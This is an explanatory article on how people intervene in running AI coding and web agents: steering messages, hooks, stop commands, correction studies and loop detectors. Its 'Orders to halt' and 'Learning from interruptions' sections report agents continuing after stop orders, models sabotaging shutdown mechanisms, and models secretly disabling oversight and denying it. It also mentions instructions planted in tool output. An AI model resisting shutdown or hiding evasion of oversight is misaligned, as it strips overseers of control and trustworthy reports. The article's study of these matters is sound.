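# Intervening in a running AI agent without stopping it

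## How an agent runs, and what it means to intervene in it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reading the result, and choosing again. People use agents to write software, search documents and operate other programs, and a single task can now take minutes or hours. A person who approves every action has to watch the whole run, but if they wait for the finished work, an early mistake can spoil everything built on it. A middle option is to intervene, which means that a person or a supervising program does something during the run to change how the rest of it goes. For example, a person might type a message, or an automatic check might block one command. Methods of intervening differ a good deal in how much they disrupt a run that was going well.

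### The cycle

A model by itself only produces text. The program around it, the harness, does everything else: it assembles the text that the model receives, runs the tools, and delivers the user's messages. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In outline it goes like this:

1. The harness puts together the context, which holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, details such as the current folder, and the user's request.
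2. The model takes in the context and produces either a tool call (a request to run something, for instance a command that lists files) or a message to the user.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness carries it out.
4. The harness appends the call and its result to the context and queries the model again.
5. When the model produces a message with no tool call, the cycle ends and control returns to the user.

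A step is one round of output, tool call and result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. In the first step the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second it reads the source file and the test file, and in the third it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. The agent then reports the fix in a closing message. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including its messages, reasoning, actions and results.

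Bolin uses "turn" to mean everything from the request to the closing message, and he notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic uses the word for a single round, which can confuse anyone reading both companies' manuals. Bolin's sense is more useful here because it covers the period when the user has handed over control.

The model has no memory of earlier calls, so Codex sends the whole history each time. An outsider can therefore change what the agent does next in roughly two ways: by changing the text the model will receive, or by changing what happens when the harness carries out the model's requests.

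Changing the text nearly always means adding to it. The provider can reuse earlier computation only where the new input begins with exactly the same text as the old, so editing an early message means recomputing everything from that point on. Bolin explains that when a user changes the agent's permissions mid-conversation, Codex leaves the original permissions message in place and appends a new one. A correction added this way follows the mistake rather than replacing it, so the model's next output depends on both. The correction may also be lost later, because the harness replaces older history with a summary as the context approaches its size limit. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, and advises putting lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts afresh with every request.

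### Where an outsider can reach the agent

Developers intervene in the cycle through hooks, small programs that the harness runs at fixed points. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* lists more than thirty such points. Most are for record-keeping or housekeeping. The points around the tool call matter most for correcting an agent.

A hook can act after the model outputs a tool call and before the call runs. It can let the call through, block it, refer it to a person, defer it, or rewrite it. One of Anthropic's examples blocks any write to a file named ".env", where developers usually keep passwords and other settings. Another adds a prefix to every file path so that the agent's files go into a separate folder. Blocking a call does not end the run. The model receives the refusal as the result of the call, and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot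 continue. If several hooks disagree, a refusal overrides the other decisions.

Once an action has returned its result, its effects have already happened, but the model has not yet processed the result. A hook that runs at this point can add a note to the result or replace it. It cannot prevent a file from being deleted by that action, but it can still influence the model's next decision. The user can also send input while the cycle is running, though delivering it has its own complications.

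Between turns, the user can reply without interrupting the agent. In Bolin's example, the agent reports that it has added a diagram, and the user answers that the diagram lacks the bike shed. This works well for a small omission, but if the agent misunderstood the request at the outset, the misunderstanding will have affected everything it produced.

A check can prevent an action only if the agent waits for it, even briefly. By default, the agent waits while a hook runs. Anthropic also offers an asynchronous mode in which the agent carries on at once, but a hook in that mode cannot block, modify or add anything to the operation, because the agent has already moved past it. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial workaround built for coding agents at Meta. A second model, the observer, starts at fixed intervals and reads the trajectory while the agent works. After each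 action, the harness checks whether the observer has finished and, if it has, inserts any advice into the context. The agent never waits, but the trajectory may have grown by several steps since the observer read it, and any action the observer would have flagged has already happened.

### Five kinds of intervention

It helps to sort interventions by what happens to the run:

- A stop ends it. The person can break off, or the harness can enforce a limit on rounds or spending. Limits are blunt instruments: a cap of two rounds on Anthropic's test-fixing job would have ended it just before the agent made the repair.
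- A pause for an answer holds the run at one point until somebody decides. The agent proposes a command, the person allows or refuses it, and the run goes on. A program can give the answer too, often so fast that nobody notices the pause.
- A nudge is advice that software adds to the context while the agent keeps working. The agent may follow it or ignore it. In Wink, the user never sees the nudges.
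- A steering message comes from the user and reaches the agent within the current turn, so that the run continues with a new instruction in its context. If the harness holds the message until the turn has ended, it is a queued message, and it can no longer affect the work of that turn.
- In a takeover the person does some of the work directly, by editing the file or running the command, and then either hands the job back or finishes it.

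These kinds of intervention overlap. Anthropic's harness can resume an ended session with its earlier context restored, so stopping a session and then giving a new instruction amounts to sending a steering message, only more slowly. A person who takes over for two minutes to repair a file also changes what the agent will find when it next opens that file.

### Flow and its three costs

Flow is the state in which an agent keeps working and stays on a sound course. An agent loses flow if it sits at a permission prompt from midnight until its owner wakes up. It also loses flow if it keeps working but a mistaken warning has led it to repair code that isn't broken.

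Waiting is the most visible drawback of intervening, and it grows with each tool call a person has to approve. If a turn contains 300 tool calls and a person needs twenty seconds to judge each one, the approvals alone take an hour and forty minutes, even if the person never leaves the desk.

The same hour and forty minutes also uses human attention, which is separate from the agent's waiting time. An agent can wait overnight without using anyone's attention, and a person can spend an hour reading the trajectory of an agent that never pauses. People also become less attentive as prompts accumulate, and start to approve them without reading.

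The third cost, the loss of a good course, is easier to overlook because the agent stays busy throughout. Nanda and colleagues write the agent's next thought and action as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the trajectory so far, any new message from the user, and background such as the system prompt and the tool descriptions. An intervention changes that input in the plainest way possible:

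next input = trajectory so far + guidance

The formula does not distinguish good guidance from bad. A false alarm enters the context the same way as a justified one and can change every later step, even in a run that would have succeeded without intervention. We can only learn how often agents ignore bad advice by measuring it.

A "lightweight" intervention causes little delay, takes little of a person's attention, and is unlikely to send a sound run off course. Meeting one or two of these conditions is not hard. Approving each action seldom misdirects a sound run, but it takes a lot of waiting and attention. Automatic nudges from an asynchronous observer cause almost no delay and take no attention. Their main risk is misdirecting the run, so a nudge is not lightweight merely because nobody noticed it.

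When a human is in the loop, the run waits for that person's approval, whereas a human on the loop may step in while the run continues. The distinction comes from supervisory control, the engineering study of operators who set goals for an automatic machine and watch over it without working its controls. In current harnesses, the choice between the two is made for each tool call, although people often apply the labels to whole systems. For example, a developer can let an agent read files freely but require a person's approval for every write to a database, so the same person is on the loop for file reads and in the loop for database writes.

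### Longer tasks

Intervening in a running agent matters mostly for long jobs, because with a five-minute job the user can wait, look at the result and start again. Agents' jobs are quickly getting longer. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, tracks this by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour. The horizon on METR's largely software tasks is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

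Those are hours of skilled human work, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rules out reading them as the time an agent spends running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would take a little under five and a half hours on a 27-hour task, which is still a long time for someone to watch a screen. By definition, half the attempts at tasks of horizon length fail.

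The exact lengths are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's published analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same held for the November result, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The case for better ways of intervening holds at either end of that range.

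Everyday work may also need more supervision than the horizons suggest. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, and it found in earlier work that agents did worse on messier ones. It also compares agents with people new to the project, such as freelancers, rather than with colleagues who have maintained the code for years. Real requests often depend on things that only those colleagues know.

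METR also reports that an agent running GPT-5, an older model, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Where the agent always succeeds, an intervention can only do harm or waste time. Intervening looks most promising on the mixed tasks, since the model evidently has the ability and a timely hint might be enough. Where the agent always fails, a hint probably won't be enough, and the person may have to supply something missing or take over.

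### An example run

In this invented example, a developer at a small company that sells booking software asks a coding agent to upgrade the library the software uses to reach its database. The developer wants the tests to pass afterwards and tells the agent to "keep support for the old settings files", because some customers still have them. The job takes 60 steps.

At step 12 the agent misreads that last instruction as a request to keep the old files, so it leaves them in place and removes the code that reads them. From step 20 to step 26 it runs the same test seven times, changing a line or two of the test's set-up each time and getting the same error. The test can't pass because it loads one of the old files. At step 27 the agent marks the test as out of date and moves on. At step 31 it proposes to delete a database table containing the settings that customers saved under the old version.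 The table has no backup. Without intervention, the agent deletes the table, carries on to step 60 and reports a successful upgrade.

Both the misreading and the repetition are realistic. Nanda and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over about 42,800 trajectories from developers' everyday use at Meta. The classifiers flagged a failure to follow instructions in about 16% of them and loops, meaning repetition without progress, in about 5%.

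In the invented run, all the trouble comes from one misreading at step 12. The proposal at step 31 to delete the table follows logically from it, since no remaining code reads the table. That proposal is the easiest mistake to catch, because a hook placed before the tool call can recognise a command that deletes a table. But refusing the command doesn't correct the misreading, which happened nineteen steps earlier. Intervening at step 12 would leave far less work to undo, though an observer has the least evidence then, because an agent removing old code during an upgrade looks much like an agent doing its job.

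## Sending a correction to an agent while it works

In the example run, one sentence from the developer could have saved the customers' settings at almost any point before step 31. The harness would have had to add that sentence to the context before the deletion, and the model would have had to change what it was doing in response. Delivering a correction is mostly a solved engineering problem, though some cases are still awkward. Getting the model to act on it properly is much less reliable.

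### From the keyboard to the model

A harness can add a message to the context only between model requests. If the user sends a message while the model is producing output or a tool is running, the harness has to either hold the message until the next request or interrupt the output or tool call.

OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes a system that holds it. The feature works with the GPT-6 family and not with earlier models. A "response" here is one stretch of model output plus any tools that OpenAI runs on its own servers, so a single turn can contain many responses. The events go like this:

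1. The application requests a response. The server starts one and sends back its identifier.
2. The user types a correction, and the application sends it over the same connection, quoting that identifier.
3. The server reports that it has accepted the message. Acceptance means only that the message is in a queue. The model has not acted on it.
4. The server finishes the piece of output it is on, along with any of its own tool work that is already running.
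5. The original response ends. Either the server cuts it short and gives the reason as "steered", or it had reached its end anyway.
6. The server starts a new response, with the correction in its input and the same settings as before.

None of these steps reverses what has already happened. Text stays on the user's screen, earlier actions stand, and tools that have started keep running. Corrections can also push a developer over budget, because OpenAI applies its limits on output and tool calls to each response separately, so every correction resets them.

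Coding agents often run their commands on the developer's machine rather than on OpenAI's servers. A correction then stays in the queue until the application sends any tool result or approval the server still needs. When the application returns the result, the server inserts the correction just before it, and the model receives both together. The queue lasts only as long as the connection, so a pending correction may be lost if the connection drops. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep a record of what they sent and compare it with the history before resending anything.

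Without that comparison, the model might get the same correction twice, or never. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) states that a harness should deliver each message to the model in exactly one request. Joshi, who built one desktop harness and tested ten others by hand, lists situations where this rule tends to break. A message may arrive just as the turn closes, or while the harness is replacing old history with a summary. Messages may also be split across separate queues, one in the window the user types in, one in the engine behind it, and a third for messages from other agents. Joshi's harness passes its test for this rule, but Joshi wrote both the harness and the test.

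Developers who build on GitHub's Copilot agent can choose how each message is delivered. In "immediate" mode, the harness adds the message to the conversation before the next model request of the current turn. In "enqueue" mode, the default, it holds the message until the turn ends and then starts a full turn for it, taking queued messages in order of arrival. If the turn ends before an "immediate" message gets in, the harness moves that message to the front of the queue, so a correction arrives after the work it was meant to change. In the example run, "leave the settings table alone", sent a few seconds before the closing message, would start a new turn after the table was already gone. GitHub advises developers to show on screen when a message has been moved to the queue this way.

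*AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from Alibaba in which an interruption instead cancels whatever the cycle is doing, even if the model is halfway through its output or a tool is still running. AgentScope keeps the partial output, attaches a note about the interruption, and stores both in the agent's memory. The interruption becomes an event in the trajectory, much like a tool result, so the model can take it into account when deciding whether to resume, revise or change course. Developers can also write their own handler, for example one that sends the user a quick reply. The user waits less this way, but cancelling a tool midway can leave its work half done, and a half-finished database upgrade may be worse than completing an unwanted one.

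OpenClaw, a harness that people can reach through chat apps such as Discord, normally lets a running tool finish. It may show the user a "Send now" link next to a waiting message, but only when it can stop the tool safely. The link interrupts the tool without ending the run.

OpenClaw's *Steering queue* also describes what happens when the model makes several tool calls in one output. If the calls run one after another and a message arrives once the first has started, OpenClaw skips the remaining calls and tells the model that they did not run. If the calls run in parallel, OpenClaw launches them all at once, so the message can't prevent any of them from running. Suppose the agent in the example had called for a test run and then the deletion of the settings table in the same output. A correction typed during the test run would prevent the deletion only if the calls ran one after another.

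When several people share a conversation, steering also raises the question of whose permissions apply. By default, OpenClaw lets one participant steer a turn that another started, and the turn keeps the permissions of the person who started it. In OpenClaw's example, Bob joins Alice's turn and can influence actions that she has permission for but he does not. An operator can switch this off, and then Bob's message gets a separate turn under his own permissions.

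### How long a correction takes to arrive

Suppose each of the seven test runs in the example, from step 20 to step 26, takes four minutes. The developer checks on the agent during the second run, at step 21, and realises from the first failure that the test needs code the agent has removed. One minute into the run, the developer types, "By support I meant the code that reads the old files. Put it back." The harness acknowledges the message at once. The test runs for three more minutes and fails. The harness then passes the failure and the correction to the model together, so step 22 is the first step the correction can affect.

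Those three minutes matter little, because the running test does no damage and the agent does nothing else in the meantime. If the model follows the correction, it avoids five more pointless test runs, saving twenty minutes, and has no reason to delete the table at step 31. The agent still has to restore the code removed at step 12 and find whatever else it has since built on the misreading.

Long waits are common even though fewer than one step in eight is a test run. If the other 53 steps take ten seconds each, the turn lasts about 37 minutes, and the seven test runs take up 28 of them. Somebody who sends a correction at a random moment therefore has about a three-in-four chance of sending it during a test run, and then waits two minutes on average.

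This delay matters much more when the running action is the harmful one, because a message typed during the deletion reaches the model after the deletion. An approval prompt can also delay a correction. If the application holds the deletion at step 31 for approval, the developer might type "no, restore the code first" into the message box instead of answering the prompt. Under OpenAI's rules, that message stays queued until the application returns an answer to the prompt. The developer has to refuse the deletion first, and the model then receives the refusal and the correction together.

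### Steering, queueing and stopping

GitHub advises queueing most messages, since a queued message can't disrupt work in progress, and steering only when an agent is actively doing the wrong thing. OpenClaw and the coding service described in Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* both steer by default. The right choice depends on whether the message changes the current job or adds another one. "Also update the installation notes" belongs in the queue, because steering it in would put a second job into the context while the first is unfinished. The developer's correction about the old settings files belongs in the current turn, because the model wouldn't receive it from the queue until after step 60. Replit users can easily fix a wrong choice by editing, reordering or deleting queued messages, or by using the "Steer now" button to move one into the active turn.

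GitHub recommends keeping steering messages short and warns that sending several in quick succession can make the agent's work worse. It gives no figures, but the warning makes sense because each correction is added to the context without replacing the earlier ones. For a significant change of direction, GitHub suggests aborting the turn and starting again.

Stopping the agent is also right when the action it is running is the problem, or when none of its work so far is worth keeping. In one example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, a user asked for an edit to a README file (the introductory notes that come with software), and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and sent the original request again, word for word.

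A message asking the agent to stop does not itself stop it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an instruction as "only another consideration the model weighs". The program around the model is ordinary software, so measures such as revoking a credential or cutting a connection will halt it. In OpenClaw, a typed request to stop doesn't confirm that anything has stopped, while the stop command takes a separate path and reports the actual outcome.

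Even a proper stop can leave work running. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in one mode of the desktop harness. The harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running and made its change. Joshi lists similar faults. An approval prompt may stay on screen after a stop, so a late click on "allow" still runs the action. The harness may also report to the model that the user denied an action when the user only stopped the run, and the model may then avoid an action that nobody objected to.

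### Whether agents take up a correction

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested mid-task corrections on web agents, which click and type in a browser. They started from WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on test websites, including a shop, a forum and a map, with automatic checks for success. For each task, they had a language model add a fault to the request and write a follow-up message correcting it. The message supplied a missing detail (an addition), corrected a wrong one (a revision) or withdrew an unnecessary condition (a retraction). The researchers reviewed all the requests and messages by hand.

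Each of six models first worked on the faulty request without the message. The researchers then replayed that run to 60% of its length, inserted the message and let the model continue. Both runs were judged on whether they satisfied the corrected request. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without and with the message, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
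|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

Every model did better with the message. Success rose over roughly the first ten actions after the message and then levelled off. But the best model still failed on almost half the tasks, and the weakest on about four in five.

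One of the paper's examples shows that an agent can register a correction and still get the answer wrong. The user asked the agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering. To apply a correction, an agent that changes things outside the conversation has to find everything that depends on the old instruction.

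In the tests by Zou and colleagues, 203 runs across six models succeeded without the retraction message, and 45 of them (22%) failed with it. The figure was 6 of 50 for Opus 4.5 and 10 of 21 for Mistral Large 3. Zou and colleagues describe such reversals as rare, which is true as a share of all 165 runs per model. Retractions caused between 5 and 10 per model, and the other two types of message caused fewer, but most of the 165 runs would have failed anyway. Some of the reversals may be chance, because a model can continue differently each time from the same point, and the comparison doesn't control for that. Even so, 22% seems high for a retraction, which only removes a condition and so ought to be about the safest message a user can send.

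The study also doesn't compare these runs with ones in which the model had the correct request from the start, so a failure might mean that the model handled the message badly or that it couldn't do the task at all. In a further experiment with up to three messages per run, success generally rose with each message, reaching 42% for Opus 4.5. Each message also supplied a missing part of the task, so this result doesn't show that frequent interruption is harmless.

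The paper also concludes that smaller models do worse when the message comes late, but I would not rely on it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical figures on every website at three of the four interruption points, which looks like a copying error. Haiku's overall figure there also contradicts the 38% it scores elsewhere in the paper. Opus 4.5 did somewhat better with later messages, scoring 47% when the message came 20% of the way through the run and 57% when it came 80% of the way through.

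*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 181 web tasks with about seven requirements each. It sent each message when the agent reached a particular stage of the task, such as seeing the search results. Messages sent at a fixed percentage of the run would reach different agents at very different stages. In the median task, the same stage came 36 percentage points earlier in one agent's run than in another's. Some messages were conditional, such as one that allowed overnight flights only if daytime flights cost over $150 more.

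The agents responded appropriately right after a message 67% to 69% of the time, but they met every requirement in only 28% (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 43% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) of tasks. These low rates are partly due to strict scoring. Missing one requirement out of seven fails the task, and a requirement counts as missed even if the agent never got far enough to receive it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which met every requirement most often, also judged the runs, so the judging may have favored it.

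A good first reaction to a correction was weak evidence of a good result. Opus 5.5 eventually satisfied 68% of a message's requirements when it first responded well, and 63% when it first responded badly. In one run, an agent correctly worked out that a condition had made a cheaper option acceptable, but then chose the more expensive one. A user who sees the agent adjust after a correction should still check the finished work.

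Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether late delivery itself does harm by giving the models 30 of the tasks twice, once with all the requirements at the start and once with some arriving later. Late delivery improved the score in 32% of the pairs, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in the rest. Opus 5.5 did worse with late delivery and GPT-6.1 Sol did better, though 30 tasks are too few to conclude much about any single model. The models usually took more actions when requirements arrived late. On this evidence, many of the failures after a correction come from the difficulty of the task, and interruption adds to the failures by an amount that varies by model.

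A correction also has to stay in effect as the agent keeps working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes the company's internal use of a model built for long tasks, reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs and that training them specifically on this helped. The harness can also lose a correction. Joshi found that when a user makes a decision by clicking an option, the harness may store it as a tool result and drop it from the next summary, even though it preserves typed messages.

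### Wording the correction

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues for restarting from an up-to-date specification after a correction. The correction is in the transcript, but the plan, the choice of files and the half-written code still follow the old assumption, so with each later instruction the model has to repair work that keeps reproducing the mistake.

*DynaRev* compares several ways of handling a user's change of mind, all with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Simply adding the new message led the agent to meet 65% of requirements on average. Rewriting all the instructions so far into one current request, while leaving the browser and the history as they were, raised this to 72% and took fewer steps. Resetting the browser lowered the figure to 59%, and resetting it with a rewritten request gave 53%, the worst result.

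The disagreement over restarting may be due to the different kinds of work involved, since a half-finished web search is mostly useful progress, while half-finished code can have the mistake built into it. Both sources favour stating the whole current request, and a third result supports this. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that withdrawn instructions kept influencing eight models' results, and that a system that wrote out the requirements still in force raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47. The user in their test changed the request before the agent began to act, so the test shows the effect of old instructions in the context without the added problem of half-finished work.

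In the example, the developer would do better to replace "Put it back" with: "Upgrade the library and get the tests to pass. The software must still read the old settings files, so restore the code that does this. Don't delete any customer settings." This takes perhaps twenty seconds longer to type, but the agent no longer has to work out which parts of the original request still apply.

### Orders to halt

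The simplest correction is an order to stop, and some models ignore it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents the harmless job of checking a server's disk space, memory and load, then writing a summary. After the agent's first or second command, an order arrived telling any automated agent to issue no further commands and report back. The order appeared as a message in the conversation in half the trials and in the output of the agent's own command in the other half.

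None of the 40 agents stopped. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was most of the remaining job. All 20 agents that received the order in a message mentioned it in their closing report, so they had noticed it but kept working. None of the 20 that received it in command output mentioned it. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are old, so the result is weak evidence about the agents people use now.

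Munirathinam later repeated the test with the order in command output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again never did. On a separate simulated task with six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials. The other five, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in a combined 8 of 100.

Agents have good reason to distrust commands in tool output, because attackers plant instructions there. The newer trials therefore don't show how the same models would respond if their own user typed "stop". The study tested only the two old models that way. A program that watched for the stop command and ended the cycle itself worked in 120 of 120 trials, which was guaranteed because stopping didn't depend on the model.

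Instructions can greatly change when current models choose to stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents analytical tasks in which they should sometimes stop because a prerequisite has failed. When the brief made clear that a justified stop counted as finishing the job, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct stops rose from 23% to 79%. But it also gave up more often on work it should have finished, and its rate of correct continuations fell from 82% to 67%. This instruction came at the start of the task, and one sent in the middle of a run might have a different effect.

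### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) works out when an agent that learns from rewards might come to avoid interruption, or to seek it. If an interruption cuts off reward, the agent may earn more by preventing it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests this in a small simulated world with a button that disables the interruption, which the agent should leave alone. Whether it does depends on the learning method. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the agent will choose the best available actions afterwards, so forced interruptions don't make the action look worse. The 2016 paper proves that Q-learning is already safe in this sense. Sarsa learns from what the agent actually does next, including any interruptions, so it needs a small modification. Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, also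 lack this protection by default. A deployed model doesn't normally learn during a run, so it learns nothing from being stopped. The problem arises if a developer trains a later version on interrupted runs and scores the interruptions as failures.

A model can also resist a stop without learning anything new during the run. Munirathinam cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials so that they could finish their task. Every message channel depends on the agent's cooperation, but *The Law of Stop* cites experiments in which models secretly switched off the mechanisms meant to oversee them and denied it when challenged.

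## Detecting that an agent is going in circles

In the example, a developer who happens to look at the screen at step 21 can stop the pointless test runs. A loop detector, a small program in the harness, does the same when nobody is looking. It compares each tool call with earlier ones and warns or stops the agent if it keeps repeating itself.

A loop is repetition without progress on the task. A program can easily find repetition by comparing two commands character by character, but progress is much harder to judge. An agent that checks on a slow build once a minute repeats itself exactly and is behaving well, whereas the agent in steps 20 to 26 changes something before every test run and makes no progress. Detectors therefore check a substitute for progress, such as a changed result or an edited file, and most of their errors occur when the substitute doesn't match actual progress.

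### Four forms of loop

The simplest loop is the same call repeated with nothing in between. YamazakiYasuhiro (2026), in *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, reports a case from the coding tool Cursor. Just after the harness had summarised the conversation to save space, the agent read lines 970 to 1029 of a file, then read them again dozens or perhaps hundreds of times. Cursor's staff confirmed that the loop continued until the user stopped it.

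In the second form, the agent alternates between two calls or repeats a slightly longer cycle. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household, where the task was to put a cool tomato in the microwave. The agent put in an uncooled one, then examined the microwave, opened it, closed it and examined it again. A detector that compares each call only with the previous one would miss this, because no two consecutive calls are the same.

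The third form is polling, in which an agent repeatedly checks whether a job has finished and gets the same answer each time. The job may be slow, or it may have crashed an hour ago.

Steps 20 to 26 belong to the fourth form, in which the actions vary but never advance the task. This form is the hardest to detect because each step on its own looks like ordinary debugging.

Agents can also repeat their reasoning without calling a tool. pi-loop-police, an add-on for the coding agent Pi, checks the first 60 characters of each reasoning paragraph and reports a loop when the same opening appears a third time. It skips code blocks, where repeated structure is normal.

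Researchers need stricter definitions so that they can count loops. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give each step a signature made of the tool call and its result:

signature of step t = (call at t, result at t)

A step is a repeat if any earlier step has the same signature, including a result that matches to the last byte, so calling a tool again and learning something new doesn't count. One repeat is enough to label the whole run as looping. *TIDE* (2026) instead defines loops by the state of the environment. A cycle is a path that leaves a state and returns to exactly the same one, and it becomes a loop when the agent immediately repeats it. That works well in a puzzle, where the program tracks the position of every piece. But in a software project, even a failed test may leave a log file behind, so the exact state might never recur.

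### How often agents loop, and why

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on CodeGym, a set of coding problems that the agent solves through many tool calls. With its full history in the context, the agent looped in 29% of runs. When the harness summarised older history after about 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), it looped in 57%.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues copied 300 histories and removed the record of the agent's latest completed call from each copy. The agent immediately repeated the call 49% of the time without the record, compared with 3% with it. Missing records are only part of the explanation. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context. Summaries that listed every attempted action led to loops in 63% of runs, slightly more than ordinary summaries did.

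Runs that loop fail more often. Across six Qwen and Gemini models working with summarised histories, an average of 60% of looping runs failed, compared with 33% of the others. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. A hard task could cause both the looping and the failure, so we can't tell from these figures how many runs a detector would save.

### Counting repeated calls

The simplest detector stores the last tool call and counts how many times in a row it has occurred. Another call to the same tool with the same arguments raises the count by one, and any other call resets it to one. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI appears to work this way, since the declarations that Google (2025) publishes for its detector include one stored call and one repetition counter. Its threshold is reportedly five. In koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of a smaller coding agent called Koda, the programmers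 comment that they set their own threshold to five to match Gemini CLI.

Koda compares only the tool's name and the first 200 characters of the arguments. If an agent rewrites one long file five times in a row, the calls may all begin with the same file name and opening lines, so Koda could count them as identical even though the agent changed something different each time.

Crush, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, looks further back. huaiyuWangh, in *fix: detect and stop tool call infinite loops*, added a check that examines the last ten steps. For each step it computes a hash, a short code that comes out the same for identical text and, in practice, different for any other text. In outline:

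```
after every step:
    if the run has fewer than 10 steps:
        continue the run
    set all counts to 0
    for each of the last 10 steps:
        if the step contains no tool call:
            skip it
        signature = hash of the name, input and output
                    of every tool call in the step
        add 1 to count[signature]
        if count[signature] > 5:
            end the run
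    continue the run
```

The sixth identical step within the window ends the run, even if other steps come in between. The code's tests also show what this check misses. An agent that repeats itself from the first step takes ten steps before the check acts. If an agent alternates between two calls, each appears five times in the window, one short of the threshold, so the agent can continue forever. Because the signature includes the output, a changing timestamp makes every step look new.

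OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* looks for several patterns separately. OpenHands is an open-source framework for coding agents, and its detector is on by default. It reports that an agent is stuck in any of these cases:

- the same action produces the same result four times;
- the same action produces an error three times;
- the agent sends three messages in a row without any input from the user or meaningful progress;
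- two actions with their results alternate;
- the harness repeatedly runs out of room in the context and fails to free any.

The OpenHands documentation gives the threshold for alternation as six or more cycles. A 2025 copy of the code reports a loop sooner, because it checks only the last six steps, or three rounds of two actions. For shell commands, that code compares the command and its exit code, the number that indicates success or failure, but ignores the output. An agent that prints a growing build log four times gets new information each time, but this version would report a loop. The current documentation says that the detector compares the content of results, which would fix the problem. The detector also compares the agent's stated reasoning before each action, so an agent that words its reasoning differently each time may go undetected.

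VT Code, another terminal agent, has a fallback detector that counts how often the agent uses each kind of tool. Within a window of ten calls, it warns at the tenth read, the fifth shell command or the third edit. It stops the agent at twice the limit, if that many calls fit in the window. The detector ignores the calls' arguments, so six edits to six different files would stop the agent. Koda's programmers deliberately left out such a rule, explaining in their comments that "editing 12 files in a refactoring is normal".

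VT Code also tries to measure progress directly. It warns after six consecutive reads or searches without an edit or command, and stops the agent after ten. This catches an agent that keeps reading without acting, but it would also interrupt one that is trying to understand a large program before changing it.

### Comparing results as well as calls

A detector that checks results can allow a repeated call that returns something new. The atomcode-core library for coding agents blocks a call only if the agent has already made it repeatedly in the current turn, with the same output each time and no change of state in between. Because an edit changes the state, the agent can rerun a test after making one.

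Yu and colleagues use a similar rule in their household and puzzle environments. For each action, they count how many times the agent has already taken it in the same observed state, which includes the agent's location, what it is carrying and what it can do next. The state excludes the step number and the history, which change even when the agent is repeating itself. When the agent proposes an action for the third time in the same state, the system intercepts the proposal before it runs. In the tomato example, the third attempt to examine the closed microwave triggered the interception.

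A detector that compares results also has to ignore differences that don't matter. An earlier version of OpenClaw's detector, since retired, left out a command's duration, its process number and other details that change on every run. The current version, described in OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, compares only tool names and arguments, not results.

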